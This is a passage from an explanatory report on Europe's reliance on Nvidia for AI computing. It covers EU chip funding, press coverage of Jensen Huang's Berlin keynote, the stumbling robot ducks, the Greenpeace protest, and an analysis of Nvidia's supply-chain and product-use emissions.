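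The Commission proposed the EU's biggest plan, the Chips Act 2.0, in June 2026 and wants to raise €120 billion by 2035 for making chips in Europe, according to Caijing. That is about €13 billion a year over nine years. Parliament and the member states were still discussing the plan in November. The first Chips Act aimed for Europe to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by value in 2030, but the EU's auditors found in 2025 that it was heading for less than 12 per cent. Even a successful European chip designer would probably have to use TSMC's factories in Taiwan for several years.

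Paddy Cosgrave, who runs the Web Summit, told Caijing that working more closely with China would serve Europe's interests and might make it more independent of the United States. Closer ties would also give Beijing the kind of influence that Europeans worry about Washington having. Running open Chinese models on European computers carries less of this risk than buying Chinese hardware, because no one in China can switch off a downloaded copy.

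Public buyers can help make Europe's AI more independent without waiting for a European GPU. In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for judging how sovereign a cloud service is, to be used in a €180 million tender. It scores ownership, law, data and operations separately, and the supply chain counts for a fifth of the total. A European cloud with Nvidia GPUs could score well on most of these and badly on the supply chain. Separate scores are much more useful than a yes-or-no judgement of whether a service is sovereign.

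A strict rule to buy European chips for AI training would be a mistake, because public centres would have almost nothing to buy. A smaller step would be to reserve some contracts for European chips that run finished models, such as Axelera's, so that their makers have a first large customer. Governments could also require publicly funded AI software to work on at least two makes of chip. Developers would have to do some extra testing now, but a ministry that wanted to leave Nvidia in 2031 would not have to rewrite its software first.

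## How did the press, analysts and protesters judge the appeal?

The first news reports from Berlin contained little about Europe's dependence on Nvidia. They differed mainly in how they described Europe. McHugh, writing for the Associated Press, called the European AI industry "lagging" in his opening sentence, then turned to the tools Huang was offering it. Reuters, whose report KSL published, opened with Huang's belief that European engineering gives the continent an edge in robotics, and only later mentioned that the United States and Asia have often left Europe behind. Both accounts are fair, though "lagging" was McHugh's word, and Huang spent the keynote praising the industry.

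*Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht Europa als KI-Schlüsselakteur* (2026), an agency report in the German regional newspaper Rhein-Zeitung, presented Europe as a key player in AI. Two days earlier, German headlines had quoted Huang on how far behind Germany was. Volker Rißka of the German technology site ComputerBase said the tone changed because Nvidia likes doing business in Europe.

Liang was less enthusiastic in DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese electronics industry publication. Her headline was about the difficulty of scaling up AI in Europe, and she described Europe as weighing innovation and competitiveness against energy demand and regulation. Many of the companies DIGITIMES covers will build Nvidia's containers, so they have an interest in how quickly Europe can use them.

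The choice of events also varied. Someone who read only the early Associated Press report would not have known that the robots misbehaved, and someone who read only Reuters would not have known about the protest:

| Report | Main angle | Robots' mistakes | Protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHugh | Europe lags, and Nvidia has tools to help | No | Yes |
| KSL | Europe's potential and Nvidia's interest in it | Yes | No |
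| Liang | Difficulty of scaling up AI in Europe | Yes | Yes |

### Who checked Nvidia's claims?

Both news agencies made clear that the faster installation time was Nvidia's claim. Reuters also said that Nvidia would profit if European industry did well. But neither report mentioned grid connections or explained that the two weeks start only once a site is ready. A reader could easily have concluded that a European company can have a working data centre two weeks after deciding to build one.

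The trade press concentrated on the products. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC*, introduced DSX POD much as Nvidia does, as a way to build AI infrastructure faster. Nvidia had promised installation in "as little as" two weeks, and the French trade magazine LeMagIT went slightly further, describing the aim as "moins de deux semaines" (less than two weeks).

Writers who made comparisons covered the claims more carefully. EconoTimes compared them with Nscale's test results, and Chang compared them with older containers.

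Kerravala and the analysts at IDC mostly discussed who would buy the product. In TaiwanPlus' *Will Europe Buy Into Nvidia’s Vision for AI?* (2026), Nick Patience, who leads AI platforms research at the American analyst firm Futurum Group, discussed the broader question of what lay ahead for the AI industry after the keynote.

The question in that title has at least two meanings. A company can buy Nvidia's equipment because it needs GPUs this year, without believing that every European company will become an AI company, so orders would be better evidence of demand for GPUs than of agreement with Huang. Basu and Butcher wrote the sharpest commentaries, which were about Huang's motives. They accepted that Europeans would take Nvidia's money and chips, and asked what Nvidia would get in return.

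### What happened with the robot ducks?

Near the end of the keynote, Huang brought four Microducks on stage. Pollen Robotics had developed these small walking robots with Hugging Face, a company best known for its website for sharing AI models. Business Insider published the fullest account, and the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 summarised it the next day.

One robot was slow to take its nap. Huang then asked all the robots to do somersaults, and only two appeared to manage it. Another robot fell behind the group, tripped and got up by itself. Huang told it to concentrate and called it over. It eventually came and sat down, and the audience laughed.

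Reuters concluded only that getting robots to follow instructions is "not foolproof", even with AI. Liang took the scene more seriously, as evidence of technical limits, while Business Insider presented it as a light-hearted interruption.

Reuters' conclusion fits the evidence best. A spectator can't tell whether a robot that stays upright failed to recognise the order, interpret it or carry out the movement. The robot that got up after tripping did something useful, since recovering from a fall is hard for a walking machine. But two somersaults out of four is far below the reliability a factory needs. A robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift and fails on one in a hundred would need help ten times.

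The ducks' mistakes are weak evidence about Europe in particular. Any company's robots can fail on stage, and a longer rehearsal might have hidden the problem.

### Why did Greenpeace interrupt the speech?

The protest came about 20 minutes into the keynote, while Huang was presenting the Vera Rubin hardware. Activists from Greenpeace Germany stood on chairs and unrolled a banner to tell Nvidia to "clean up your dirty business". They also projected the message onto the stage, according to Greenpeace International's *Greenpeace disrupts NVIDIA’s CEO keynote speech at NVIDIA GTC Conference* (2026).

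One protester asked Huang what he was doing about Nvidia chips found in Russian drones, then about "environmental destruction" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang Nvidia GTC keynote disrupted by Greenpeace protest*). Huang told the security staff, "Give her a chance." Stanciuc (2026), in *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang*, reports that he called the issues important but asked to get through his keynote. McHugh adds that he promised to talk to the protesters later and asked security not to handle them roughly.

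Huang's reply was courteous but answered neither question. Stanciuc found that Nvidia's live blog of the keynote left out the interruption, and ComputerBase reports that the published recording was edited to remove it too. Companies often edit their event videos, but this edit means viewers will not learn that anyone raised the subject.

The question about drones apparently referred to an August statement by Ukraine's defence intelligence service, which said it had found a Jetson Orin module in a Russian S-71 cruise missile. Jetson Orin is a small Nvidia computer that can process camera images inside a robot or drone, so it is part of the physical AI that Huang was promoting. 凤凰网科技 points out that, in the statement, the service did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying Russia. Distributors sell these modules to many kinds of customers, and a module can be resold several times before it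 reaches a weapons factory.

Early coverage made the protest look as if it was mainly about the war. Tom's Hardware and Stanciuc both put Russian drones in their headlines. At that point Greenpeace had not yet published a statement, so reporters had to rely on the banner and what the activists shouted. The full statement, which Greenpeace also distributed through a press-release service, does not mention Russia and is mostly about energy and the environment. It makes three demands:

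- Nvidia should invest substantially in additional renewable energy.
- It should extend its target of 100 per cent renewable energy to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030.
- It should set up independent audits of its subsidiaries, distributors and outside sellers, to ensure that its products do not end up in military equipment or help to violate human rights.

The last demand is much broader than the question about Russia. Taken literally, it would also keep Nvidia's products out of equipment for the Ukrainian and German armies, and many Europeans would oppose that. An audit aimed only at sales that break sanctions would be easier to defend and probably easier to carry out.

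Benjamin Stephan, who campaigns on big technology companies for Greenpeace International, also criticised the spread of data centres, linking it to damaged water supplies and higher electricity bills. But most of the demands were not new or specific to Europe. In March 2026 Greenpeace had called on Nvidia to decarbonise its supply chain, using billboards on a truck that circled the company's conference in San Jose, according to Greenpeace (2026). Greenpeace East Asia made the same demand for renewable energy by 2030 in its own campaign.

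### How strong is the environmental evidence?

The main evidence is a September 2026 analysis by eight campaign groups. *NVIDIA'S AI Climate hoax* (Joshi, 2026) summarises two easily confused findings, that emissions from Nvidia's supply chain have grown by 725 per cent since 2020 and that using its AI products in 2025 caused about as much pollution as a Russian state-owned coal company. Euronews put the second finding in its headline, *Nvidia chip use pollutes as much as a Russian coal giant* (2026), and the first in its summary.

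The supply-chain figure is the more reliable of the two because it comes from Nvidia's own data. An increase of 725 per cent means emissions were a little over eight times as high. Nvidia's sales grew even faster, from about $11 billion in the year to January 2020 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Emissions per dollar of sales have therefore probably fallen, partly because each chip costs more, but the effect on the climate depends on total emissions.

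Greenpeace East Asia puts these indirect emissions, called scope 3, at 10.7 million tonnes in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. It also found that renewable sources supplied only about a quarter of the electricity used by Nvidia's top suppliers in East Asia. Suppliers such as TSMC also make chips for other companies, so that share covers their whole business, not just their work for Nvidia. Greenpeace East Asia's earlier analysis, *Nvidia's Green Illusion*, used suppliers' answers to a 2023 questionnaire, which would not reflect newer contracts for wind or solar power.

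The comparison with the coal company is an estimate, because Nvidia does not disclose emissions from the use of its products, but a rough calculation suggests that they are large. At 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the level of the German grid, one gigawatt of computing running all year would cause about 3.1 million tonnes of emissions. Ten gigawatts would cause 31 million tonnes, nearly three times the supply-chain figure. Europe 2031 put the world's AI computing at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Nvidia's chips account for most of that, although they do not all run at full power.

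The campaigners are therefore right that Nvidia should publish a figure for the emissions from the use of its products. But the companies that run the chips also report emissions from the electricity they buy, so adding their figures to Nvidia's would count the same emissions twice.

### What is Nvidia's answer?

Nvidia has mostly answered through its own publications. It did not reply to the eight groups before their deadline, and Business Insider was still waiting for a comment when it reported on the protest. In 2025, a spokesperson declined to comment on an earlier Greenpeace ranking, according to Euronews.

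Nvidia's strongest claim is that it matches all the electricity used in its own offices and data centres with clean energy. Its audited figures for the 2026 financial year support this, but the emissions total depends heavily on the accounting method. Nvidia reports 568 tonnes of emissions from purchased energy after counting its clean-energy purchases, and 308,891 tonnes using the average emissions of the grids that supply its buildings.

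Even the higher figure is only about 3 per cent of the 10.7 million tonnes of indirect emissions. Greenpeace is therefore right to focus on the supply chain, because even perfectly run offices would hardly change Nvidia's total.

Nvidia also has two newer targets for its 2030 financial year, measured from 2023. NVIDIA (2025) promises to halve emissions from its own operations and purchased energy, and to cut emissions per unit of computing from the use of its GPUs by 75 per cent. Neither target limits emissions from making the chips.

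The second target is ambitious, but it allows total emissions to rise. Cutting emissions per unit of computing to a quarter of their current level lowers the total only if the amount of computing grows less than fourfold. At the recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, computing would quadruple in about 18 months.

Nvidia's broader defence is that AI will be good for the climate overall, and that efficient chips and flexible demand will help the move to clean energy. Joshi's group disputes this. Flexible demand can help a grid at busy times, as the London trial suggests. But a postponed training job still has to run, so delaying it by three hours reduces emissions only if the electricity is cleaner later.

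Huang has accepted part of Greenpeace's argument. Greenpeace East Asia reports that when activists confronted him in Taipei earlier in 2026, he acknowledged that investing in renewable energy with suppliers was important. The group still wants him to set a date and a target.

The strength of the environmental objection also depends on where the data centres are built, which the protesters did not discuss. Making a GPU causes the same emissions wherever it ends up, but running it causes less where electricity is cleaner. A one-gigawatt data centre would cause about 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year at 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly the French level, compared with 3.1 million tonnes at the German level. If a company is going to use the GPUs anyway, putting them in France or Sweden could avoid a lot of emissions.

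That comparison is less favourable if the new data centre uses clean electricity that would otherwise have replaced coal or gas power elsewhere. Greenpeace's demand for additional renewable capacity addresses this problem, and it would make sense for data-centre operators in Europe as well as for Nvidia.
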